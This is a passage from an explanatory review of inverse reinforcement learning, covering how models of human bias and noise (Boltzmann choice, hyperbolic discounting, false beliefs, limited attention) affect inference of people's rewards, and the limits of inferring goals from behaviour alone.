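| Simple rule based on the time to a collision | 48.5% / 1.17 | 79.4% / 0.67 |

The standard method uses soft values like those of the Boltzmann path model, so this study tests variable depth against a relative of Boltzmann noise, using real behaviour. The model whose depth varies with the state beat the other models that learn a reward, but a simple rule about collisions predicted the drivers' behaviour better than any of them.

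Giving all five actions equal probability would result in a cross entropy of 1.61. The new method barely improves on that for the pedestrians, and the standard method is far worse because it often assigns almost all the probability to the wrong action. Mixing several planners spreads the probability more evenly, and most of the improvement in cross entropy appears even when the mixture ignores the state. The share of correct predictions is therefore better evidence for foresight that changes with the situation. Making the depths depend on the state raised that share by 3.0 percentage points for the pedestrians and 4.3 for the drivers.

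It is less clear that h measures how far ahead a person looked. Kim and colleagues show that if the estimate of later rewards were exact, planners of every depth would receive the same training signal on average, so the planners differ only because their estimates are imperfect. Near a car, the inferred depth fell for pedestrians and rose for drivers, but the drivers' individual shifts were hardly reproducible across training runs. The researchers also point out that choices that merely became noisier near a car could produce such a shift. They propose testing the measure by varying the time pressure on the same person.

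They also compared the inferred depths with questionnaire answers. Depth varied less among more anxious pedestrians, with a correlation of −0.30, but the correlation was no longer significant after adjusting for how well people played. More impulsive drivers changed their depth more near other cars, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment.

The different account of foresight improved the predictions but left the inferred reward much the same, which is the most interesting result for an observer who wants to know what people value. The rewards from the new method and the standard one had an average correlation of 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Two runs of the new method agreed only slightly better, at 0.80 and 0.87. This doesn't show that either reward is right. Kim and colleagues do not treat theirs as the person's true reward, and the planners' training also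 included the game's bonus or penalty at the end of each attempt.

### Telling short foresight from a taste for what is near

Someone who chooses the nearer of two options may not have looked further ahead, or may like the nearer one better. Suppose a café one step away is worth 4 points and another, three steps away, is worth 5. If short foresight is modeled as discounting by a factor of γ per step, the near café is worth 4γ and the far one 5γ³, so anyone whose γ is below 0.89 prefers the near one. A person with perfect foresight who values the near café at 6 makes the same choice.

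If both cafés are the same distance away, the short-sighted person switches to the one worth 5 and the other person does not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general result of this kind for people who choose according to soft values. An observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from their behaviour in environments that differ enough. Behaviour under two different discount factors is also sufficient if the reward is the same.

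The proof about discount factors assumes they are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where they are unknown. It shows that if the wrong discount factors are used, either no reward fits the behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and this reward may be wrong.

An observer's mistake about γ may or may not show up in the choices between the cafés. Suppose Ann has a γ of 0.9 and Ben a γ of 0.5, both value the near café at 4 and the far one at 5, and both choose by the Boltzmann formula at β = 1. Ann goes to the far café 51% of the time and Ben 20%. An observer who wrongly believes that Ben's γ is 0.7 can still explain both figures exactly by inferring that Ann and Ben value the cafés at 5.0 and 6.3, so these choices don't reveal the error. But when both cafés are two steps away, Ben goes to the better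 one 56% of the time, while the observer expects 65%. No pair of values fits all the choices with the wrong γ, so the observer has a reason to reconsider it.

Yao and colleagues found in their experiments that with more than two people, there was usually a reward that fitted for only a small set of discount factors. In many cases, an observer could therefore identify both the foresight and the reward. This assumes that everyone has the same reward, which is reasonable for one of their examples, doctors deciding how quickly to take patients off a ventilator. The doctors want much the same thing and may differ mainly in how far ahead they look. The assumption is much less reasonable for people choosing a café. If Ben's tastes can differ from Ann's, the observer can't learn anything about his foresight from her choices.

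A discount factor also describes limited search imperfectly. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor can reproduce a strict cut-off, because discounting always gives later rewards some weight. More importantly, discounting depends on how far away a reward is, not on how hard it is to find. The orange star is equally far away in both mazes, so someone who discounts the future should make the same choice in each, and so should someone who dislikes walking. Only a walker with a limited search has a reason to choose differently. An observer can therefore test for limited search directly by making the route easier to find without shortening it, for instance by putting up a sign.

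## The doughnut shop and the inattentive driver: false beliefs, weak self-control and limited attention

Some mistakes persist even when the options are easy to find. A walker may know the way to two places to eat but be unable to walk past the nearer one. A careful driver may misunderstand how a car moves on ice, or may not have noticed the ice. Boltzmann action noise assumes that people value their options correctly when they choose. These people do not, and they are likely to repeat their mistakes.

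### Giving in on the way to the café

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe a walker, Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat. One doughnut shop is near her starting point, and an identical one is just off the shortest path to a vegetarian café. Alice sets off along that path but stops to eat at the second doughnut shop. This is inefficient whatever she wanted, because she could have gone to the nearer shop for a doughnut or kept walking to the café.

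Their explanation is that Alice prefers the café but gives in to temptation. They model this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward that is d steps away by

1/(1 + kd)

where a higher k means more impatience. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

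Distance can have the same effect as delay. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 points, and a meal at the café is worth 24. The café is always three steps further away than the second doughnut shop.

| Where Alice is | Value of the second doughnut shop | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 5 steps from the shop | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 steps from the shop | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| 1 step from the shop | 5.00 | 4.80 |

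Alice prefers the café until she is one step from the nearer doughnut shop. When she sets off, that shop is four steps away and worth only 2.0, so she ignores it.

Alice could not change her mind like this with exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by a constant γ for each step. The three extra steps would multiply the café's value by γ³ relative to the doughnut's wherever she stood. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

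Alice is what economists call a naive planner, because she expects to go on ranking the options as she does now. A sophisticated planner, whom Evans and colleagues call Beth, has the same tastes but predicts her own reversal. She knows that the short route will end with a doughnut, so she values it at 1.67. If a longer route of ten steps avoids the second shop, it is worth 24/11, or 2.18. That is more than the 2.0 of the nearer doughnut shop, so Beth takes the longer route to the café. If the detour took 12 steps, it would be worth only 1.85, and she would go to the nearer shop instead.

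In the formal model, both planners choose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to discounted values, but they predict their own next step differently. The naive planner keeps counting delays from the present moment, while the sophisticated planner restarts the count from zero, as she really will when she gets there. Each restaurant has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so the model can represent food that is especially tempting when the planner is at the door.

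### What a Boltzmann observer infers from the same walk

An observer who doesn't account for temptation has to explain Alice's lunch by her tastes or by noise. Suppose each step loses her 0.5 points, β = 1, and the observer considers two possibilities, that the café is worth 3 points more to Alice than a doughnut or 3 points less. Two of her choices on the walk matter most.

| Choice | Probability if she prefers the café | Probability if she prefers doughnuts |
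|---|---|---|
| Sets off towards the café, not the nearer shop | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Turns into the second doughnut shop | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.37 |

After one walk, an observer who started at even odds puts the odds that Alice prefers doughnuts at 2.8 to 1. If Alice does the same thing every day, the odds after ten walks are about 30,000 to 1. Letting the observer estimate β as well doesn't help. The best fit is then a walker who much prefers doughnuts, hardly cares about distance, and picks her first street at random.

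Evans and colleagues let their observer consider more explanations. It infers tastes, beliefs, noise and impatience together, and allows for planners who don't discount as well as naive and sophisticated ones. From Alice's walk, it concludes that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner. If she is naive, the café in the example above must be worth between 18 and 25 points to her. Below 18, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 25, she would have resisted the second shop.

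Procrastination can be misread in the same way. In slides about this work, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper within eight days. Doing the work loses the person 1 point once, then brings a reward of R for each remaining day. A person without time inconsistency does the work promptly if R is above about 0.17, and otherwise never makes the promise. For a naive planner with k = 1, waiting until tomorrow halves the loss as seen from today, a gain of 0.5, but gives up one day's reward, which is discounted to R/2. This planner therefore puts the work off every day if R is below 1, even when helping the friend is worth several times the effort.

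After watching someone promise to help and then do nothing, an observer who assumed no time inconsistency inferred that the person's choices were very noisy and that the person cared little about helping. An observer who allowed for discounting inferred a higher, though still low, value for helping.

### How people explain the walk

Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants had seen the walker go to the vegetarian café twice and knew that the walker was well informed. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's walk or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. They gave lower ratings to the explanations that the walker wanted a change or simply liked doughnuts or long walks.

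In the second experiment, 31 people wrote explanations of Alice's walk and 40 of Beth's, without information about earlier walks. Temptation was no longer the favourite explanation. People more often suggested that the walker had a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or a particular taste, such as liking the second shop better. The model also ranked temptation below these explanations, because temptation fits the walks only for a narrow range of tastes.

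In the third experiment, 50 people saw three walks by one person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café after a detour like Beth's. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. Of the 50 participants, 27 (54%) thought the walker preferred the café, which is indistinguishable from an even split. This is still evidence against the rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since that rule would have led everyone to answer doughnuts.

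As in the gem puzzle, the researchers invented the walker, so these experiments can't show that the model infers anyone's tastes correctly. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

### Landing a spacecraft with the wrong physics

Someone with perfect self-control can still act on a false belief. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who steer a vehicle sensibly given their beliefs about how it moves, but whose beliefs are wrong. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so they may steer as though the vehicle would stop when they let go of the controls.

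Their simplest simulated user is mistaken about what the buttons do. Suppose this user wants to reach a square five steps to the left, but the button they think means "left" moves them down. They press it, move down, and press it again. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise and a loss of 1 point per step treats the first press as 7.4-to-1 evidence for a target five steps below, and each later press as about 12-to-1 evidence. After four presses, the odds on the wrong target are over 12,000 to 1.

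To avoid this, an observer has to learn what the user believes about the controls. The method of Reddy and colleagues starts with tasks whose goals the observer already knows, and looks for the beliefs that would make the user's actions sensible. It assumes that people choose by the soft values introduced earlier, but with the user's believed dynamics T in place of the real ones. The program adjusts T and the soft Q-values together to minimise

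−Σ ln P(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ (Q(s,a) − E_T[R + V(s′)])²

where E_T is the average over the next states s′ that the user expects. (Later rewards may also be discounted.) The first term is small when the recorded actions are probable. The second is zero when the Q-values are exactly those that someone who believed T would compute, and the constant ρ sets how strictly the program enforces this.

One task is not enough to identify the beliefs. If a user always heads for the same target, a belief that every button leads straight there would explain any behaviour. The researchers use several tasks with different targets, because one set of beliefs must then explain the user's actions in all of them. They can also restrict the beliefs to movements that some button really produces, so that the user can only be wrong about which button does what.

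In simulation, the method unscrambled the buttons well when they were scrambled the same way everywhere on the grid, and less well when the scrambling varied from square to square. It also recovered the beliefs of a simulated user who ignored inertia and so kept overshooting the target. When Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer unknown rewards from users with scrambled buttons, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed, while a version that used the learned beliefs succeeded. Learning rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

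The researchers tested the method on people with the video game Lunar Lander, in which a player fires three engines to land between two flags. Twelve participants each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate the strength of gravity. The belief that best explained their play was that the game ran more slowly than it did, which would make all the forces weaker. Each player's own rounds led to the same estimate as the pooled rounds of earlier players, so the players shared this error.

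The assistant used these beliefs to work out where the player expected the lander to go next, then chose the action that would actually take it there. It didn't need to know where the player wanted to land. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were significant. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why.

| Statement | Without help | With help |
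|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The difference was significant on the fourth statement but not on the third. Players felt that the assistant did what they intended, even though it often replaced their inputs.

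The players' real beliefs can't be observed, so the evidence for the inferred beliefs is that assistance based on them helped. Slow reactions could produce the same result. A player who understood gravity perfectly but fired the engines too late would also look like someone playing a slower game, and would also benefit from an assistant that cut the lander's average speed by 30%. The study did not compare this assistant with any other form of help. Under either explanation, the errors had a consistent direction, and an observer who knew it could correct them.

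Beliefs can also go wrong gradually, as people forget. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated an agent that looks at an object in one room and then has to walk to the matching end of a corridor. At each step, it may forget the object. With a 40% chance of forgetting, the agent learned to look at the object for longer, and with a 70% chance it went back to check. With no memory, it guessed without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would have to treat the trips back as noise or as a preference for being in the room. Zhu and colleagues could estimate the rate of forgetting from at most 100 steps, though only for simulated agents.

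### Ice that the driver doesn't notice

A person who understands ice can still drive onto a patch they haven't noticed. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans well but considers only some of the surrounding objects. They call the chosen set of objects a construal, C. For example, a driver overtaking on a motorway needs to consider the car in front and the car in the next lane, but can ignore one parked at the roadside.

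The driver picks a construal at the start of the drive and then follows the plan that would be best if nothing else existed. The probability of a construal is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is the reward the plan actually earns, given all the objects that are there. |C| is the number of objects in the construal, so each object adds a point of mental effort. H(C) represents habits of attention by adding a weight λ for each object of a given kind. A negative λ means that the driver tends to overlook that kind.

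In the paper's small driving game, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive. A car that drives onto ice slips to one side with probability 0.4. A driver with λ = −10 for ice is likely to notice a patch only if doing so improves the plan by more than 11 points, 10 to overcome the habit and 1 for the effort. If the patch lies between two cones, noticing it saves about 4 points on average (0.4 × 10), so the driver nearly always overlooks it. If it lies between two parked cars, a slip would lose 200 points, 100 for the crash and 100 for the missed goal. Noticing it then saves about 80 points on average (0.4 × 200), so the driver steers round it. A driver with λ = −100 would overlook both patches.

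An observer can infer a driver's habits from the drives by adding up, for each possible λ, the probability of the observed actions under every construal. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers, each with 125 drives. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the weight for parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car loses so many points that most drivers notice the cars that matter whatever their habits are, so their driving reveals little about those habits.

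They also asked whether an ordinary observer could explain such driving without mentioning attention. They simulated 100 drives along one road by a driver with λ = −10 for ice, who often drove over two icy patches between cones. They gave the ordinary observer the rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. It could add a bonus for driving on ice, as though the driver enjoyed it, and also adjust β, the discount factor, and a separate probability of choosing an action completely at random.

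Even with all of these fitted, the driver in the observer's model behaved differently from the original driver. The original driver crossed the two icy patches about equally often, whereas the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes missed the goal. A bonus can make ice more attractive to the fitted driver, but that driver still plans for it to be slippery.

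The test doesn't rule out every reward. The bonus depended only on the kind of square. A separate reward for every action on every square would presumably have done better, since Yu and colleagues proved that any fixed policy is rational under some reward. But that reward would describe only this road and would be useless for predicting what the driver does on another. Banerjee and colleagues chose the road to show that the failure can happen, so the test doesn't measure how often it does.

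### Twelve minutes of simulated driving

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method in realistic traffic using ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. In each scene, a car had to give way, merge or change lanes. A neural network trained to drive in a simulator controlled one car, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. To imitate limited attention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the network. In one motorway scene, a driver that could see only the vehicle ahead went round it almost as well as a driver that could see everything. A driver that could see only a vehicle behind drove straight for its destination and crashed.

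The habits of attention now depended on how far a vehicle was from the driver's line of travel, whether it was heading the same way, and whether it was getting closer. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different habits and recorded 80 nine-second drives by each. They could reliably recover each driver's habits from these 12 minutes of driving, and more data improved the estimates only slightly.

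The test used real traffic but simulated the inattentive drivers. These drivers followed exactly the model the observer assumed, including its simplification that a driver notices one vehicle at the start and never looks again. The result shows that the calculation is feasible in heavy traffic. Finding out whether people's attention works this way on the road would take an experiment with human drivers, which Banerjee and colleagues name as an important next step.

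### Errors with a direction

Random slips cancel out as an observer sees more behaviour. A walker who turns into the doughnut shop by accident on one trip in five still reaches the café on the other four, so more walks make the preference clearer. But Alice turns in every time, and the players who fire their engines too late and the driver who overlooks ice also repeat their own mistakes. If an observer treats such errors as noise, more data of the same kind makes the observer more certain of the wrong conclusion, as with the odds of 30,000 to 1 on doughnuts.

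Boltzmann noise doesn't specify which way a person tends to err, so an observer can't use it to correct for a bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a paper and still misses the deadline. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who assumes only that the student's choices are noisy can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

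*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models a person's self-control as a contest between a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. It shows that an observer who treats that person as a single rational decision-maker can infer the wrong goals and recommend changes that leave the person worse off. Such an observer might suggest that Alice take a quicker route to the doughnuts.

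### A separate model for every bias

These methods correct for the bias by including it in the model, but each works only because its designers supplied something that cannot be inferred from the behaviour alone.

| Study | What the observer infers | What the observer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Tastes, beliefs and impatience | Discounting follows a hyperbolic curve, and planners are either naive or sophisticated |
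| Reddy and colleagues | Beliefs about how a vehicle moves | The goals of the training tasks, the real dynamics, and that beliefs stay the same |
| Zhu and colleagues | The rate of forgetting | The way in which memories decay, and how the world works |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Habits of attention | The rewards, and a list of possible habits |

Different assumptions can also explain the same behaviour. Hyperbolic discounting and the contest between two systems are different accounts of the same weakness, and the participants who explained Alice's walk by a closed shop or a better doughnut needed neither. If Alice simply likes the second shop's doughnuts more, an assistant that accounts for temptation but not for this preference may steer her away from a lunch she would have enjoyed. Including more explanations reduces that risk, but it makes each walk weaker evidence of what she prefers.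 Even after three walks, the model of Evans and colleagues inferred the walker's preference with only 59% confidence.

We also can't know when the list of biases is complete. *What are biases, anyway?* describes an attempt to build simple examples of agents with preferences and biases. Many different constructions were possible and none seemed universal, because the word "bias" covers quite different kinds of things. If a bias is missing from the list, an observer will have to attribute it to noise or, if it recurs, to the person's preferences. Boltzmann noise requires no list, and where people's errors are small and varied, as with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, it may be more useful than a precise model of a bias they don't have.

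Even with the right model of a person's bias, an observer may not know what the person wants. Skalse and Abate imagine someone for whom buying a gym membership is worth −1, then exercising is worth −16, and the later benefit is worth 30. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. An observer who knows these values and exactly how the person discounts still has to decide whether the mistake was buying the membership or going home.

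## What a wrong error model does to the inferred reward

To help the person with the gym membership, a machine has to determine which choice is the mistake, though it can predict what the person will do without determining this. This matters for aligning AI systems with human goals because one proposal is to have a system infer what people want from their behavior and then act on that inference.

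In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a machine with unlimited computing power that knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The machine could imitate the person perfectly, but to do better than the person, it would also need an error model to identify which actions are mistakes. Christiano argued that "rational agent plus noise" is a poor model of people because their decisions come from many interacting processes, and there is no obvious way to divide the result into a goal and a set of errors.

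### Simulated people with known biases

Measuring how wrong an inferred reward is would require knowing the person's true reward, which nobody does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people whose rewards and biases they had chosen themselves. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state to someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′|s,a) (r + γV(s′))

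The maximum is over the available actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | An average that gives better actions more weight | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities | Likely outcomes seem even likelier, or all outcomes seem more equal | Too much or too little faith in one's control |
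| Probabilities | Good or bad outcomes seem likelier than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Large amounts count for less than their full size, and losses may count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Roughly the larger of the two replaces the sum | Caring only about the best moment |
| Discounting | A lower γ, a limited number of steps, or hyperbolic discounting | Short-sightedness |

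The test of the biases used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. An observer watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each of 64 rewards the person might have. The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer who ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 rewards equal probability would score ln 64, or 4.16.

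Observers who treated everyone as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10 were far worse at inferring the reward than observers who knew the bias. In some cases they would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

Suppose a nearby prize is worth 1 point and a distant one is worth either 0 or 4, with even odds. A person who can't see as far as the distant prize always takes the nearby one, so their choice is no evidence about what the distant prize is worth. But an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise at β = 1, and ignores the cost of walking, lowers the probability that it is worth 4 from 0.5 to 0.06. The observer's log loss is then 2.80 if the prize is worth 4 and 0.06 if it is worth 0, an average of 1.43, compared with 0.69 if the observer had kept even odds.

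Part of the damage in the simulations comes from the high β, which makes the observer very sure of every inference. At β = 0 the observer learns nothing and keeps the prior, so the best choice of β can't do worse than the prior on average. But in cases like this one, β = 0 may be the best choice.

In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still inferred the reward much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer who mistook a person's limited horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse.

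### When a known bias makes behaviour more informative

For every kind of bias except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found some strength at which an observer who knew the bias learned more from 30 steps of a biased person's behaviour than from a rational person's. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

In one small grid, for example, a large prize is worth 4 points and a smaller one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person always detours to the large prize, so their route is the same in both cases. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller prize if it is worth 1, so an observer can infer its value from their route.

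Boltzmann noise can help an observer infer how strong a preference is. Someone who never makes mistakes always chooses tea over coffee, whether tea is better by 1 point or by 2. At β = 1, a noisy person chooses tea 73% of the time if it is better by 1 point and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. The observer needs to see many choices to tell these rates apart.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulator with four possible rewards. The table shows the typical probability that an observer gave to the true reward. It also shows how closely the reward inferred by a second method matched the true reward, where 1 is a perfect match.

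| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability of the true reward | Match of the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

With a horizon of seven steps, the driver merged between two other cars whatever the reward was, so the observer did no better than guessing. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, which distinguished that driver from drivers with other rewards.

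Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But the advantage of short-sighted behaviour over rational behaviour depends on a precise model of the bias, and the observer was given one in these tests.

### How much a small error in the model matters

In practice, error models are always somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the ones the observer assumes.

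When actions are continuous, a nearly correct model of a person's mistakes can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that divergence and for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters θ is more than half of the largest possible.

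For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if their θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The observer sees the person pick exactly 1 and infers a θ near 1. But the person's θ may be near 0, with a quirk that makes them a billion times likelier than the model predicts to pick a number within half a trillionth of 1. They would still pick such a number only about three times in 10,000, so the divergence is just 0.006, yet the inferred θ is at the wrong end of its range.

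Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. The bias has to occur at exactly the recorded actions, and those actions are unrepresentative of the person. A few more recorded choices would show that this person usually prefers low numbers.

Their second result gives a condition under which the error stays in proportion:

average of |inferred θ − true θ|² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the divergence averaged over the states the person visits. The condition is strong log-concavity, which means that each action's log probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere with curvature at least c, so the likelihood has a single peak.

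The curvature limits the error in the inferred θ. With plenty of data, the true θ fits the behaviour worse than the inferred θ by at most D. The curve falls so sharply from its peak at the inferred θ that any θ within D of the peak's height, including the true one, must be close to the inferred θ.

The strength of this guarantee depends on c. When someone chooses between two options at β = 1, the curvature is the product of the two choice probabilities. It is 0.25 when the options are equally good, 0.045 when they differ by 3 points, and 0.0066 when they differ by 5. With a divergence of 0.01, the inferred gap could be off by up to 0.67 points if gaps never exceed 3, and by up to 1.7 points if they can reach 5. A large gap is hard to measure because the person almost never picks the worse option.

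The condition can also fail for ordinary behaviour. Suppose going up leads to two prizes, one worth θ and the other 10 − θ, and the person can take only one. A third prize of fixed value lies in another direction. Going up is best when θ is very low or very high, but not in between, so when the person goes up, the likelihood of θ has two peaks. A small error in the model can then move the observer's estimate from one peak to the other.

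The guarantee is useful only if D is small, and repeated mistakes can make D large. The Boltzmann formula gives route A a probability of 27%, so D is 1.3 for the commuter who always takes it. The paper also derives limits on D for particular biases, but they can be very loose. For example, the limit is 167 if the person's discount factor is 0.97, the observer assumes 0.98, five actions are available and no reward exceeds 1.

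The experiments were more encouraging. In three small grids, the observer inferred how much a goal was worth to simulated people who underestimated their chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In each grid, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the divergence shrank.

In another test, ten people played a version of Lunar Lander in which the landing pad could be off to one side. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players and blended it with a nearly optimal pilot to make a series of error models. As the share of human play in the model increased, the observer estimated the pad's location more accurately. But this blending moves the model directly towards how people actually play, while researchers who have to guess at a bias might improve their model in one respect and make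 it worse in another.

### Learning the errors from data

An observer could try to learn the bias instead of guessing at it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to reproduce how a simulated person turns rewards into actions, then used the network to infer rewards.

Separating the planning procedure from the reward requires giving the network extra information or an added assumption. In one version, the observer knows the rewards in some tasks and can learn the person's planning from those, much as Reddy and colleagues learned players' beliefs from tasks with known goals. In the other, the network starts as a nearly optimal planner and then adapts to the person's behaviour, on the assumption that people are not too far from rational.

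Learning the planning procedure could give better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the harm from using it in place of exact planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The researchers concluded that, for now, observers need a middle way between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases.

A better network might remove the loss from approximate planning, but it would still need that initial help, because without any assumptions about how people plan, no amount of behaviour is enough to infer their reward.

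### Behaviour alone does not separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with a person's behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly that behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

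Any behaviour is compatible with any reward under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The commuter who takes route A every day could therefore be any of the following people.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always does what is best | Taking route A is worth 1 and anything else 0 |
| Always does what is worst | Taking route A is worth −1 and anything else 0 |
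| Takes route A whatever the rewards are | Everything is worth 0 |
| Plans sensibly but keeps to old habits | A short journey is worth the most |

More data can't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. This makes the problem worse than the ordinary ambiguity of rewards, which an observer who knows that people act optimally can mostly remove by watching them in enough different environments. When the observer doesn't know their planner, every reward still has a planner that fits their behaviour, however many environments the observer watches them in.

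Whatever an assistant does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some compatible reward.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out a commuter who always does the worst thing, even though that sounds far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest program that describes them both. A program for any compatible pair needs only a short addition to produce the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a program for the behaviour also needs only a short addition to produce any of the first three rows of the table, so those three explanations are among the simplest.

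Preferring simple explanations doesn't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. Saying that a person wants a short journey and plans fairly well is about as simple as saying that they want a long journey but plan as if they wanted a short one.

The fourth row is probably more complex than the first three, though the argument for this is not a proof. A sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and an explanation that treats this as a bias has to include details such as the effect seeming to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument,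 so behaviour alone does not determine which actions should count as mistakes.

Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The results hold for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum are short to write.

It may still be possible to infer people's goals. We often agree on what counts as a mistake, as viewers did when the agent in the gem puzzle wasted its key. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to err. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a machine needs them too because it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

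The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. With β above zero, it rules out a commuter who always chooses the worst action and one who ignores rewards. This greatly narrows the possible rewards, but the behaviour doesn't guarantee that the true reward is among those that remain.

### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when an observer with a wrong error model still infers the true reward. They assume unlimited data, so the observer knows the person's action probabilities in every state. The observer then picks a reward that would produce those probabilities under the assumed error model. That model is robust to another way of behaving if, for every true reward a person behaving that way could have, any reward the observer could pick is equivalent to the true one.

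Two rewards can be equivalent in the weaker sense that they have the same optimal policies, or in the stronger sense that they rank all policies, including the bad ones, in the same order. The definition also requires that the assumed model can reproduce the person's behaviour and that it works when it is correct.

| Assumed model | Tolerated errors, for the same optimal policies | Tolerated errors, for the same ranking of all policies |
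|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann action noise | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely in every state and no action has zero probability | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong β |
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |

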